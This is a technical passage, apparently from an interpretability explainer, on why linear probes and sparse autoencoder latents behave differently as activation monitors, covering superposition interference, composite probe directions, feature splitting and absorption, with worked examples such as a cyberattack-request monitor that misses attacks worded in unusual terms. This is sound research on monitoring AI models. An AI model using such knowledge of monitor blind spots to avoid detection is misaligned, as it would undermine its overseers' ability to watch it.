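A monitor only needs to know whether a feature is present. Garg and colleagues found that even when features are simply on or off and the probe only has to put each input on the correct side of a threshold, the required number of dimensions still grows as (k²/log k) log(m/k). Adding a constant and an increasing activation function to each probe doesn't lower this requirement, because if an input without the feature scores higher than an input with it, an increasing function can't reverse their order. The σ of a ReLU SAE has the same limit, although the SAE's output looks much cleaner than a probe's.

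### Interference from random directions

These results are about the worst case. The input in step 5 activates the k features that add the most error to one probe's score, and ordinary text may never contain that combination. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that when feature directions are random, d of order k log m is enough for all the scores on a typical input to be accurate with high probability.

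Suppose a model has d = 4,096, every active feature has a strength of 1, and each probe is its feature's own direction, with a length of 1. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, which is 1/64 or 0.016. These overlaps have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of their number. With 50 active features, the interference has a standard deviation of about √50/64, or 0.11. If all the overlaps had the same sign, the interference would be about 50/64, or 0.78.

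The standard deviation of the interference is √(k/d) when k other features are active. With k in the tens or hundreds, the interference closely follows a bell curve, so we can calculate how often it exceeds 0.5, the point halfway between "absent" and "present". The last column of the table is calculated for a target feature assumed to be present on 1% of tokens.

| Other active features | Standard deviation of interference | Tokens without the target that score above 0.5 | Share of scores above 0.5 that are true detections |
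|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 in a million | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% | 94% |
| 200 | 0.22 | 1.2% | 46% |
| 500 | 0.35 | 7.6% | 11% |

With 50 active features, the scores are nonzero everywhere and vary slightly from token to token, but the target still stands out clearly. With 500, the probe fires on one in thirteen tokens where the target is absent. Because the target is rare, these false detections outnumber the true ones by about eight to one. In 10,000 tokens, 100 contain the target, and the probe fires on about 92 of them and about 750 of the other 9,900.

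AUROC does not reveal this problem. In the case with 500 active features, a random token with the target feature outscores a random token without it about 98% of the time, a result that would count as excellent in most papers.

A model with 4,096 dimensions falls short of the 20,000 needed to guarantee accurate scores for a million features on every possible input. But in the row for 100 features, a given probe would wrongly exceed 0.5 on only about 7 tokens in 10,000. A monitor doesn't need the full guarantee, because it needs only a few probes to work on the text it is run on.

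Vompa checked the bell-curve approximation in simulations with up to 24 active features and 64 to 512 dimensions. The approximation closely matched the observed failure rate when failures were rare. But the simulations used artificial features, and Vompa describes the connection to real language models as speculative.

It is hard to say which row of the table is closest to a real model. We can't infer this from the number of active latents in an SAE, because researchers choose that number. For the residual stream at layer 20 of Google's Gemma 7B, the gated SAEs in the 2024 paper had between 8 and 212 active latents per token, depending on the sparsity penalty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents. They built a toy dataset with an average of 11 active features per input and trained an SAE that could use only 5.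 It learned mixtures of correlated features instead of the true ones. It also had a lower reconstruction error than an SAE with the correct features and the same limit of 5 (2.73 against 4.88), so choosing between them by reconstruction error, the usual measure of quality, would select the wrong one. If they are right about real SAEs, the first row of the table may be too optimistic, but the last row isn't necessarily correct.

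Interference also depends on how strong the features are. When their strengths are unequal and their directions are random, the variance of the interference is the sum of the squared strengths divided by d, so a few strong features can disturb a probe as much as hundreds of ordinary ones. In the earlier example of a token with one feature at a strength of 10 and a hundred others at 0.05, the strong feature typically moves the score by 10/64, or about 0.16, while the hundred weak ones together typically move it by less than 0.01. All 101 features still contribute to the score, but the weak ones hardly change it.

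### Interference from related features

There are good reasons to doubt the convenient assumption that feature directions are random. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and then recover lists of the words that appear in Wikipedia passages, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. When the compression was severe, or when training penalised large weights, words that often occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", received similar directions. If a passage contains "December", interference raises the reading for "Christmas", which usually helps because the two words tend to appear together. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. Their networks still used a ReLU with a negative constant to remove interference that didn't help.

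*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar view of full-sized models, arguing that these models use overlapping directions to encode relations between features and to share information. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) predicts overlaps of about 1/√d, as random directions would have, among the features a model represents strongly. It predicts much larger overlaps among those the model represents weakly, because there isn't room for every feature to be nearly perpendicular to the rest.

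Related features can produce high scores even when few features are active. Suppose that 50 features are active on a token where the target feature is absent, and that five of them each have a small positive overlap of 0.1 with the probe, about six times the typical random value. Together these five add 0.5 to the score. The other 45 add random interference with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the score is above 0.5 on about half of such tokens. If all 50 features were unrelated to the target, the score would be above 0.5 on three in a million.

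Researchers could test any probe for these two kinds of interference. If the interference is random, the false detections should have no common theme, and the scores should spread about as widely as those along a random direction of the same length. If related features cause it, the false detections should be similar to each other, so a probe for cyberattacks would give its highest false scores to text about topics like firewalls and passwords. I expect the second pattern for most safety concepts, because many other concepts are closely related to them.

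Random interference thus explains why scores are nonzero and graded, but it explains frequent high scores only if hundreds of features are active at once. If fewer are active, frequent high scores must come from features related to the probe's direction.

### What a threshold can and cannot fix

Small nonzero scores do not harm a monitor if they stay below its threshold, but even rare exceptions add up over a long text. The survey on superposition gives an example of how a cut-off can remove interference. Two features, each either on or off, share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, so the activation is the first feature minus the second. A linear probe for the first feature scores 1 when only that feature is present and −1 when only the second is. A ReLU turns the −1 into 0. If each feature is independently present on 1% of inputs, the ReLU readout accounts for about 99%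 of the variance in each feature, while the best linear readout accounts for half.

When both features are present, however, they cancel and the activation is 0. No threshold can recover them, because the activation is also 0 when neither feature is present.

Large interference causes a similar problem. In the example with 500 active features, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 increases the share of detections that are correct from 11% to about 71%, but the probe then misses half of the tokens that contain the target. Rescaling the activations doesn't help because, as Vompa points out, it multiplies the signal and the interference by the same factor. A threshold can separate tokens perfectly only if every token with the feature scores higher than every token without it. This is hardest for weak features. A feature with a strength of 0.3 is less than three standard deviations above zero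 even when only 50 others are active.

A threshold that works on one kind of text may also fail on another, because different features occur together in each. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained on synthetic data in which some pairs of concepts never appeared together, then tested on those missing pairs. They show that a linear probe can classify the training combinations perfectly and still fail on new ones. A company that sets its threshold on everyday conversations therefore can't assume the false positive rate will be the same on computer code, for example.

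Nonlinear methods could in principle do better. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave such a method the true feature directions, it recovered the active concepts almost perfectly, even in new combinations. But nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, and the directions that SAEs learned in the paper's synthetic tests were often badly wrong. On Pythia-70M, a very small model, a nonlinear method with a learned dictionary outperformed probes on the raw activations. However, it must solve a separate optimisation problem for each activation, so it loses much of the computational efficiency that makes probes attractive as monitors.

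## Probe directions that combine many features

A probe is trained on labelled examples, and training gives weight to whatever helps separate the positives from the negatives. The resulting direction can combine dozens of features, and the score then depends on all of them. The last section treated a probe as aimed at one feature, with interference from others because the model has too few dimensions to keep them apart. A probe that combines many features can have dense scores however many dimensions the model has.

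### What the mean difference contains

If every activation is a sum of features, the average activation of a class is a sum of the same features at their average strengths. Subtracting the negative average from the positive one gives

w = Σ (average zⱼ in positives − average zⱼ in negatives) aⱼ

where Σ runs over all the features. Each feature direction enters the probe with a weight equal to the difference in that feature's average strength between the two classes. A feature drops out only if this difference is zero, and nothing in the formula singles out the feature the researcher had in mind.

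Suppose a company trains a probe to detect requests for help with a cyberattack. The target feature has a strength of 1 in every positive example and is absent from every negative one, so its weight is 1. Twenty other features, for things like passwords, firewalls and command-line code, each appear at a strength of 1 in 40% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, so each has a weight of 0.3. All 21 feature directions are perpendicular and have a length of 1. A token's score is then the sum of the weights of its active features.

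| Active features | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Two of the others | 0.6 |
| Target alone | 1.0 |
| Six of the others, without the target | 1.8 |
| Target and eight of the others | 3.4 |

A token with six of the other features scores well above a token with only the target. If the twenty other features occur independently within each class, 88% of the negatives have a nonzero score, and 13% score higher than a token with only the target. The probe still has an AUROC above 0.999, because a typical positive contains the target and about eight of the other features, while a typical negative contains only two of them.

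A probe direction that combines many features can produce nonzero, graded and sometimes high scores even when the features are all perpendicular to each other, so adding dimensions would not prevent these scores.

Logistic regression also combines features. If the weights start at zero and the classes are the same size, the first training step moves w along the difference between the class means. Each later step adds or subtracts multiples of the training activations, so w remains a weighted sum of those activations, and therefore of the features in them.

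### The Fisher discriminant

The mean difference ignores how much the scores vary within each class. The Fisher discriminant is the direction that makes the gap between the class averages as large as possible relative to that variation. Write Δ for the mean difference and C for the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how the entries of the activation vary together among examples of the same class. Along a direction w, the gap between the average scores is w·Δ and the variance within a class is w·Cw, so the quantity to maximise is

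(w·Δ)² / (w·Cw)

At the maximum, a tiny change to w leaves this ratio the same. Setting its derivative to zero shows that Cw must be a multiple of Δ, and multiplying by the inverse of C gives

w ∝ C⁻¹Δ

When feature directions are perpendicular and the features vary independently within each class, this formula divides each feature's weight in the mean difference by the feature's within-class variance. In the cyberattack example, each of the twenty other features has a within-class variance of 0.165, averaged over the two classes, so each gets a weight of 0.3/0.165, or about 1.8.

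The Fisher discriminant gives the target more weight when its strength varies less, so it comes close to isolating a steady target but relies heavily on correlated features when the target is patchy. If the target's strength is 0.8 on half of the positives and 1.2 on the other half, its average variance is only 0.02 and its weight is 50. Six of the other features then score 11 together, far below the target alone. If the target instead has a strength of 2 on half of the positives and is absent from the rest, its average strength is still 1, but its variance rises to 0.5 and its weight falls to 2. This could happen if researchers label whole conversations and the feature is active on only some tokens. The six other features still score 11 together, while the target alone scores 4 where it is active.

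### Filters and patterns

The Fisher discriminant can even give weight to something that does not differ between the classes. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give an example from brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one channel measures a signal of interest plus a strong heartbeat, and a second channel measures only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second channel contains none of the signal, but its weight is equally large in magnitude.

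In another of their examples, the class averages differ only in the first channel, but the best weights are (1, 2). The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and the second has almost none. The weighted sum reaches 0.92 because the second channel helps cancel noise in the first.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the way the signal shows up in the data an activation pattern. In the heartbeat example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). A probe direction is a filter, whereas a feature direction is a pattern. The "cat" probe from the previous section, with weights (1, −0.75), was also a filter. It differed from the cat direction so that "happy" would not affect its score.

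Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix of all the data gives its pattern, which measures how strongly each entry of the activation varies with the probe's score. The filter and pattern point the same way only if the entries are uncorrelated with each other, which is hardly ever true of brain recordings and is not true of activations.

This conversion does not reveal the target's feature direction. For a Fisher discriminant, the pattern is the mean difference Δ. The conversion removes the weights that only cancel noise but keeps those of every feature that is more common in one class, so the cyberattack probe's pattern would still include the features for passwords and firewalls.

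### Graded scores for a yes-or-no property

Some of this grading is exactly what a good probe should produce. Assume that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with different averages but the same covariance C. To find out how likely it is that x belongs to the positive class, we compare the two probability densities at x. The logarithm of each density contains a term that is quadratic in x, and because the classes share the same C, these terms cancel. What remains is linear:

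log [P(positive given x) / P(negative given x)] = w·x + b, with w = C⁻¹Δ

The constant b depends on the class averages and on how common positives are. With the right b, the Fisher discriminant's score is the log-odds that the example is positive, and it converts to a probability in the same way as a logistic-regression score. A request either asks for help with a cyberattack or does not, but the evidence can be strong or weak, so a middling score means uncertainty about which is true.

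Under the same assumptions, the AUROC determines how widely the scores should spread. The table gives the values for negative examples when both classes are equally common.

| AUROC | Average score of negatives | Standard deviation | Negatives above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −1.6 | 1.8 | 18% |
| 0.98 | −4.2 | 2.9 | 7% |
| 0.999 | −9.5 | 4.4 | 1.4% |

Even a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 would give negatives widely varying scores, with 7% of them scoring above zero. No other classifier, linear or not, could separate these classes better, so this much density is not evidence that the probe is faulty.

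The same reading works for independent features that are either on or off. Suppose the cyberattack probe can't use the target feature. Each of the twenty others is four times as common in positives as in negatives, so its presence multiplies the odds by 4 and its absence by 2/3. If six are present and fourteen absent, the odds are about 14 to 1, a probability of 93%. This assumes that half of all examples are positive, as in the training data. If only one in a thousand is positive, the same evidence gives a probability of 1.4%. The constant b should then be 6.9 lower than in training, which is why the usual cut-off of zero can be far too low for ordinary text.

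Real activations are not exactly Gaussian. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes to detect false or unsupported answers on three open models and three datasets. Statistical tests rejected a Gaussian distribution in all nine combinations, so reading the probe score as log-odds is an approximation.

Their results also show how much the covariance matters. The mean difference had an average AUROC of 0.834. A Fisher discriminant with shrinkage, which pulls a noisy covariance estimate towards a simpler one, reached 0.920. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights reached 0.952.

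Lee and colleagues conclude that a single direction dominates the signal, because removing the mean difference from the activations reduced a probe's performance to chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because once the two classes have the same average activation, the best weights for logistic regression are all zero, however else the classes differ. The direction they removed may also itself be a sum of many features.

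### The best probe and the best steering direction

If a probe simply pointed along the direction that a model adds for a concept, the probe's direction should also work well for steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Afshin Sadeghi and Daniel Becker compared probing and steering in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

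They could not use C⁻¹Δ as it stands. C has several thousand rows and columns, and they had fewer training examples than that, so their estimate of C had no inverse. They added a constant λ to its diagonal instead:

w = (C + λI)⁻¹Δ

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w points along the mean difference. As λ falls, the covariance counts for more and w moves towards the discriminant. Their unit for λ is τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

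The researchers tested each direction as a probe by how well it separated true from false answers to trivia-style questions, or positive from negative Yelp reviews. For steering, they measured how far it shifted the model towards true answers or positive words. They also adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, since otherwise a direction could score higher just because it was applied more strongly.

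The best probes had a λ close to τ and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ was an excellent probe but had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. But for sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered better than both. The intermediate direction's advantage shrank or vanished when the probing and steering texts were the same. The best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best probe was, in all three models and for both concepts.

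The distinction between filters and patterns explains most of this. For probes towards the discriminant end of the family, the cosine between w and the mean difference was between 0.25 and 0.46, so about 6–21% of the probe's squared length lay along the mean difference. The rest of w adds nothing to the gap between the classes' average scores. It helps the probe by cancelling variation within the classes, but it is mostly wasted in steering.

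That large cancelling part also contributes to every token's score. Because it was fitted to the variation in one dataset, text that varies in other ways can change the score without any change in the concept. This is a plausible reason why a probe with excellent held-out results might give erratic scores elsewhere, but Sadeghi and Becker did not test it, and their truthfulness results come from a single dataset.

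### Probes written in terms of latents

An SAE offers a way to look inside a probe direction. Since the SAE approximates an activation as a sum of decoder directions dᵢ multiplied by latent values fᵢ, the score is approximately

s ≈ constant + Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used this sum to decompose a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B. They ranked the SAE's 16,384 latents by the size of their overlap with the probe, w·dᵢ, and separately by how sensitive the model's own "True" or "False" answer was to them. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

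They then removed sets of 16 latents from the activations. Removing the 16 with the largest overlap changed the model's answer for about 6% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked highly on both lists changed it for 12%, even though this moved the probe's score less. Much of what this probe measures therefore correlates with the model's answer without causing it.

A latent can overlap strongly with the probe direction but rarely fire, so Tiwari and colleagues made another selection that also took the latents' values into account. It shared only 3 latents with the top 16 by overlap. Removing it shifted the probe's score by about 40% and changed 18% of the answers, the same share as removing the entire probe direction. In this case, a few latents accounted for most of the effect on behaviour, but much of the score came from elsewhere.

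Logistic regression on the same data gave the most troubling result for anyone who wants to know what a probe detects. Changing the penalty on large weights barely affected the probe's training accuracy, which stayed between 98% and 100%, but it greatly changed which 30 latents had the largest weights. About 23 of the unpenalized probe's top 30 remained under a weak penalty, and only about 4 remained under a strong one. Two probes can therefore agree on nearly every training example while combining largely different features, and they may disagree on ordinary text.

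How many features a probe combines seems to depend on the concept. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced probe scores back through Gemma 2 2B using transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that imitate a model's multi-layer perceptrons with sparse latents. In the layers where the toxicity probe worked well, a few strongly active latents dominated its score. The contributions to the truthfulness score were more spread out. Removing the latents that mattered only to the toxicity probe cut its average score from 103 to 41 and never changed the model's next word. Doing the same for the truthfulness probe cut its score by less than a third and changed the next word a quarter of the time.

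Probes on models other than language models also mix features. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a probe for blonde hair on image embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in one shared space. They computed the probe's overlap with each dictionary entry and named the entries automatically. With their own type of SAE, the leading entries had names such as "blond girl" and "blonde woman", so the probe had also picked up gender, which is correlated with hair colour in that dataset. With a standard SAE, the list included "cactus" and "polar bear". Kaushik and colleagues attributed this to bad naming, so such a list can mislead when its labels are wrong.

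A probe can also succeed when no single latent matches the concept. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) studied a model that estimates where neutrinos come from. A linear probe predicted how large the model's error would be with an AUROC of 0.925, but none of the SAE's 1,024 latents passed validation for that property. The SAE accounted for over 99% of the variance in the activations, so the information was probably spread over many latents rather than missing from the dictionary.

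A linear probe can predict a property by combining enough varied features, even if the model has no separate feature for that property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed pairs of numbers through an untrained network with random weights. Once the network had about 100 outputs, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly. Yet the numbers accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the outputs, compared with over 99% in a network trained to represent them with a penalty on large weights.

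### Harmful intent in Gemma

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared a probe with single SAE latents at detecting prompts in which the user wants to do something harmful. They expected the SAE to help most on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to learn accidental patterns than one that could use the whole activation.

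The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set 1,014, and the test set 3,850. The test set was designed to differ from the training data. It drew on other sources, disguised harmful requests in ways absent from the training data, and included harmless tasks built around harmful-looking text. The probes used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar test set. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes that combined about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar examples, but lost more accuracy on the unfamiliar test set than the ordinary probe did. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

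Smith and colleagues suspect that several explanations are true at once. Harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model, in which case the SAE works as intended and the probe captures "a mix of tons of concepts". Or the concept may be simple, but the SAE represents its components badly or omits some. The latents for accidental patterns may also be just as clean as those for the real signal, so making a probe sparse would not favor the real signal.

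Their linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions, with every latent available, help to choose between the explanations. If harmful intent were only a mixture of concepts already in the dictionary, these probes should have matched the ordinary one. They nearly did on familiar data, but on the unfamiliar test set their AUROC was 0.04 to 0.05 lower. The ordinary probe ranked only about one pair in a thousand wrongly, and a loss of 0.04 means about forty more in every thousand. The dictionary must therefore have been missing something useful.

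I think the results suggest both that the probe adds up at least several concepts and that the SAE misses or distorts some of them. More than one latent could also be needed because SAEs sometimes split one concept across several latents. Still, the probe that was free to combine everything generalised best, perhaps because new disguises seldom removed all of its cues at once.

### What a composite direction means for a monitor

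A probe does well on unfamiliar data only if the cues still accompany the concept. The earlier mean-difference probe for cyberattacks shows what happens when they don't, if we use it in a monitor that fires on scores above 1.5.

| Kind of text | Target | How often each other feature appears | Share that fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack requests like those in training | Present | 40% | 99.9% |
| Harmless text like that in training | Absent | 10% | 1.1% |
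| Attack requests in unusual terms | Present | 10% | 61% |
| Harmless text about security | Absent | 40% | 87% |

This monitor looks almost perfect on held-out data from the same sources as the training set. But a network administrator would set it off constantly, and it would miss about four in ten attacks that avoided the usual vocabulary.

Raising the threshold to 3 would reduce the alarm rate on harmless security text from 87% to 13%, but the monitor would miss a quarter of the ordinary attack requests and nearly all of the unusual ones. The threshold applies to the sum, and the same sum can come from the target feature or its companion features.

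Before deploying a probe, a company can check for this by measuring how often the probe fires on harmless text full of related topics, or by breaking down the scores of false alarms into contributions from SAE latents. If the direction is composite, many related latents should each contribute a little to these scores. The SAE may miss part of the score, as it apparently did for harmful intent, so the breakdown is better for finding unwanted features than for proving that there are none.

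Changing the training data is a more direct remedy. Each companion feature has weight in the mean difference because it is more common in the positives. If the company added enough harmless security text to make the password and firewall features equally common in the negatives, their weights would fall to zero and only the target feature's weight would remain. The monitor could then no longer use those cues to help detect requests where the target feature is weak. If the model has no separate feature for the concept, the monitor would have little left to detect.

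## Feature splitting and absorption: one concept, several latents

A probe can fire far more often than any SAE latent for the same concept, even when both work correctly. An SAE often has several latents for one concept, so each latent fires on only some of the inputs that the probe fires on.

### How a latent splits

Bricken and colleagues, who first described feature splitting, trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same one-layer model. One of their examples is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three. One fired mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on strings that decode into readable text. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more. Latents sometimes merged as well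 as split when the dictionary grew.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) formally defines a broad latent as split when narrower latents together fire on roughly the same inputs as it did, with little overlap between them. The training penalty discourages overlap because any input in the overlap would need several active latents instead of one.

Whether an SAE prefers one broad latent or several narrow ones depends on how often the variants of a concept appear together. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers an SAE that pays a penalty λ for every active latent. Suppose k variants are present at once, and a shared latent leaves an error of α² for each of them. The shared latent then costs λ + kα², while separate latents cost kλ, so the shared latent is cheaper when

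λ > α²k/(k − 1)

If only one variant is ever present at a time, k is 1 and no penalty is high enough to favour the shared latent, so a dictionary with enough room will tend to have a separate latent for each variant. Zhang tested the formula on families of related words, such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear", in SAEs for a small Pythia model. The distance between general and specific latents closely followed the predicted order at layer 11 (a partial correlation of −0.91 on held-out word families) and less closely at layer 6 (−0.61).

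### What splitting does to firing frequency

Suppose a concept is present on 10% of tokens, and an SAE divides it evenly among twenty latents that never fire together. Each latent fires on 0.5% of tokens, while a probe that detects the whole concept without mistakes fires on 10%. By the cutoff that Sun and colleagues use for dense latents, the probe is on the border of being dense, and every latent is far below it.

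The gap is smaller if the latents overlap. If two of the twenty fire on each token where the concept is present, each latent fires on 1% of tokens on average.

Splitting explains frequent firing only where the concept is present. On the other 9,000 tokens, all twenty latents are zero and so is their sum, so splitting gives no reason for the probe's score to rise there. If the probe fires on 15% of tokens, splitting can explain why the rate is well above 0.5%, but not why it is above 10%. The extra 5% must come from something else, such as interference or a probe direction that combines many features.

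Splitting cannot affect a probe's scores, because the SAE is not part of the model. Training a larger dictionary may make latents fire less often, but it doesn't change the model's activations or the probe's scores.

### Absorption

Sometimes a general latent remains in a larger dictionary but stops firing on some tokens it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. One latent fired on most tokens that start with the letter S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of positives it finds, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not fire on the token "short". A latent specific to that word fired instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

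An example shows why training favours absorption. Suppose the features "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and each has a strength of 1 when present. The word "short" needs two active latents without absorption, but under absorption the "short" latent points halfway between the two directions and can rebuild the activation alone, with a value of √2 (about 1.4).

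| Token | Latents without absorption ("starts with S", "short") | Latents with absorption | Probe for "starts with S" |
|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| short | 1, 1 | 0, 1.4 | 1 |
| tall | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries rebuild all three activations perfectly, but on "short", absorption reduces the number of active latents from two to one and the sum of their values from 2 to 1.4. Training therefore favours absorption whether it limits the number of active latents or penalises the sum of their values. *C²R* (2026) proves for a two-latent case that both kinds of sparsity training favour splitting and absorption over the ideal solution when the reconstructions are equally good.

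Chanin and colleagues found the same result in an artificial dataset. A general feature was present on 25% of inputs, and a specific feature was present on 5%, always together with the general one. The general latent fired only on the 20% of inputs where the general feature appeared without the specific one. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them.

In Gemma, the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent did on its tokens, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S when asked for the first letter. Once the latent's component along the probe direction was removed, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant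 effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. No SAE's best latent matched the probe's F1 score. The exact rates are less certain. Chanin and colleagues think their rates are too low, because they counted only cases where one absorbing latent dominated and the main latents did not fire at all. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the rates also depend on three thresholds set by hand, with no estimate of false positives.

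Absorption widens the gap between the probe and the latent in the same way as splitting. In the table, the probe fires on "short" but the general latent does not. Neither fires on "tall".

### Probes against groups of latents

If the probe's only advantage were that it covers the whole concept, a group of latents should do just as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with groups of latents on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The tasks ranged from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another.

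"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" compares probes trained on SAE latents with probes that use a model's activations directly. For each dataset, it runs Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of every text through an SAE, selects the latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples, and trains logistic regression on them. It uses 16 latents for a readable probe and 128 for an accurate one. The methods that use activations directly are ordinary logistic regression and four others, including nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

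They then measured how much a researcher would gain by adding SAE probes to the available methods. For each dataset, they chose the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and scored it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes gave no average advantage in any of these tests. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

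A latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it never fired on the French phrase. If it had been tested only on English, it would have seemed to represent the whole concept.

SAE probes looked better when they used each latent's highest value across all the tokens of a text, beating methods limited to the last token on 19.6% of datasets. That figure fell to 8.7% when the competing methods could also combine tokens.

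Splitting alone doesn't explain these results, since 128 latents should easily cover a concept split into twenty. The SAEs may also lose some of the information that probes use, as the DeepMind study of harmful intent suggested. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a perfect list of the model's features might not help much in training a probe, so the results don't show that SAE latents fail to match features.

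Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured more directly how many latents a concept involves. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and studied SAEs for Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They trained classifiers to predict each concept from the latents, recorded how much each latent contributed, and computed two scores:

- Disentanglement is high if each latent helps to predict only one concept.
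- Completeness is high if a single latent is enough to predict a concept, and low if many latents contribute equally.

Most of the SAEs' latents were specific to one concept (high disentanglement), but most concepts involved many latents (fairly low completeness). Adding more latents to a classifier generally stopped improving it at around 10, although classifiers using ReLU SAEs were still improving at 50. Ordinary probes identified the concepts better than the SAEs did, except when two concepts nearly always appeared together in the training data.

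The sentences were artificial and the concepts simple. If even tense takes about ten latents, a concept such as deception may well take more.

### Keeping the general latent

Researchers can also design a dictionary to keep both general and specific latents. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) arranges about 24,000 latents for GPT-2 small in a tree, where a child latent can fire only when its parent does. Training also requires the parents to reconstruct the activation as well as they can without the children, so the parents have to represent something useful on their own.

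In the twenty-latent example, such a dictionary could have one parent that fires on 10% of tokens, as often as the probe, and twenty children that fire on 0.5% each. But the parent would add an active latent on every token where the concept is present, which ordinary SAE training discourages.

Latents with the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so the twenty-latent example's assumption of no overlap is fairly realistic for this kind of dictionary. Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on measures of splitting and absorption, and both did better than an ordinary TopK SAE. Matryoshka SAEs are an earlier design in which progressively larger parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct the activation.

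Cao and colleagues also show that a latent that fires whenever several others do is not necessarily their parent. One latent in their dictionary had no clear meaning but fired on 20% of tokens, including nearly every token where many specific latents fired. Another fired strongly on words like "today" and "morning" but weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so it looked like the parent of a latent for political parties. They therefore also require the parent's direction to align with the child concept's direction, which they estimate with a linear probe.

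### Groups that change with context

The latents that represent a concept in one sentence may not all be active in another. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel". Adding one to five adjectives typically switched off 20–60% of the latents that had been active on the noun, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The losses were larger with more adjectives.

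Absorption is probably not the main reason. Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce it, showed the same pattern. In the middle layers of the smallest model tested, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the model's computation. Around 80% of these had pre-activations near zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative.

Thresholds can make a small change in pre-activations look large. Suppose ten latents each have a pre-activation of 1.1 and a JumpReLU threshold of 1. If an adjective lowers every pre-activation by 0.2, all ten latents switch off and the sum of their activations falls from 11 to 0, while the sum of their pre-activations falls only from 11 to 9. A linear probe has no threshold, so its score would change gradually in a case like this, which is an advantage of dense scores.

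### Is the concept one unit in the model?

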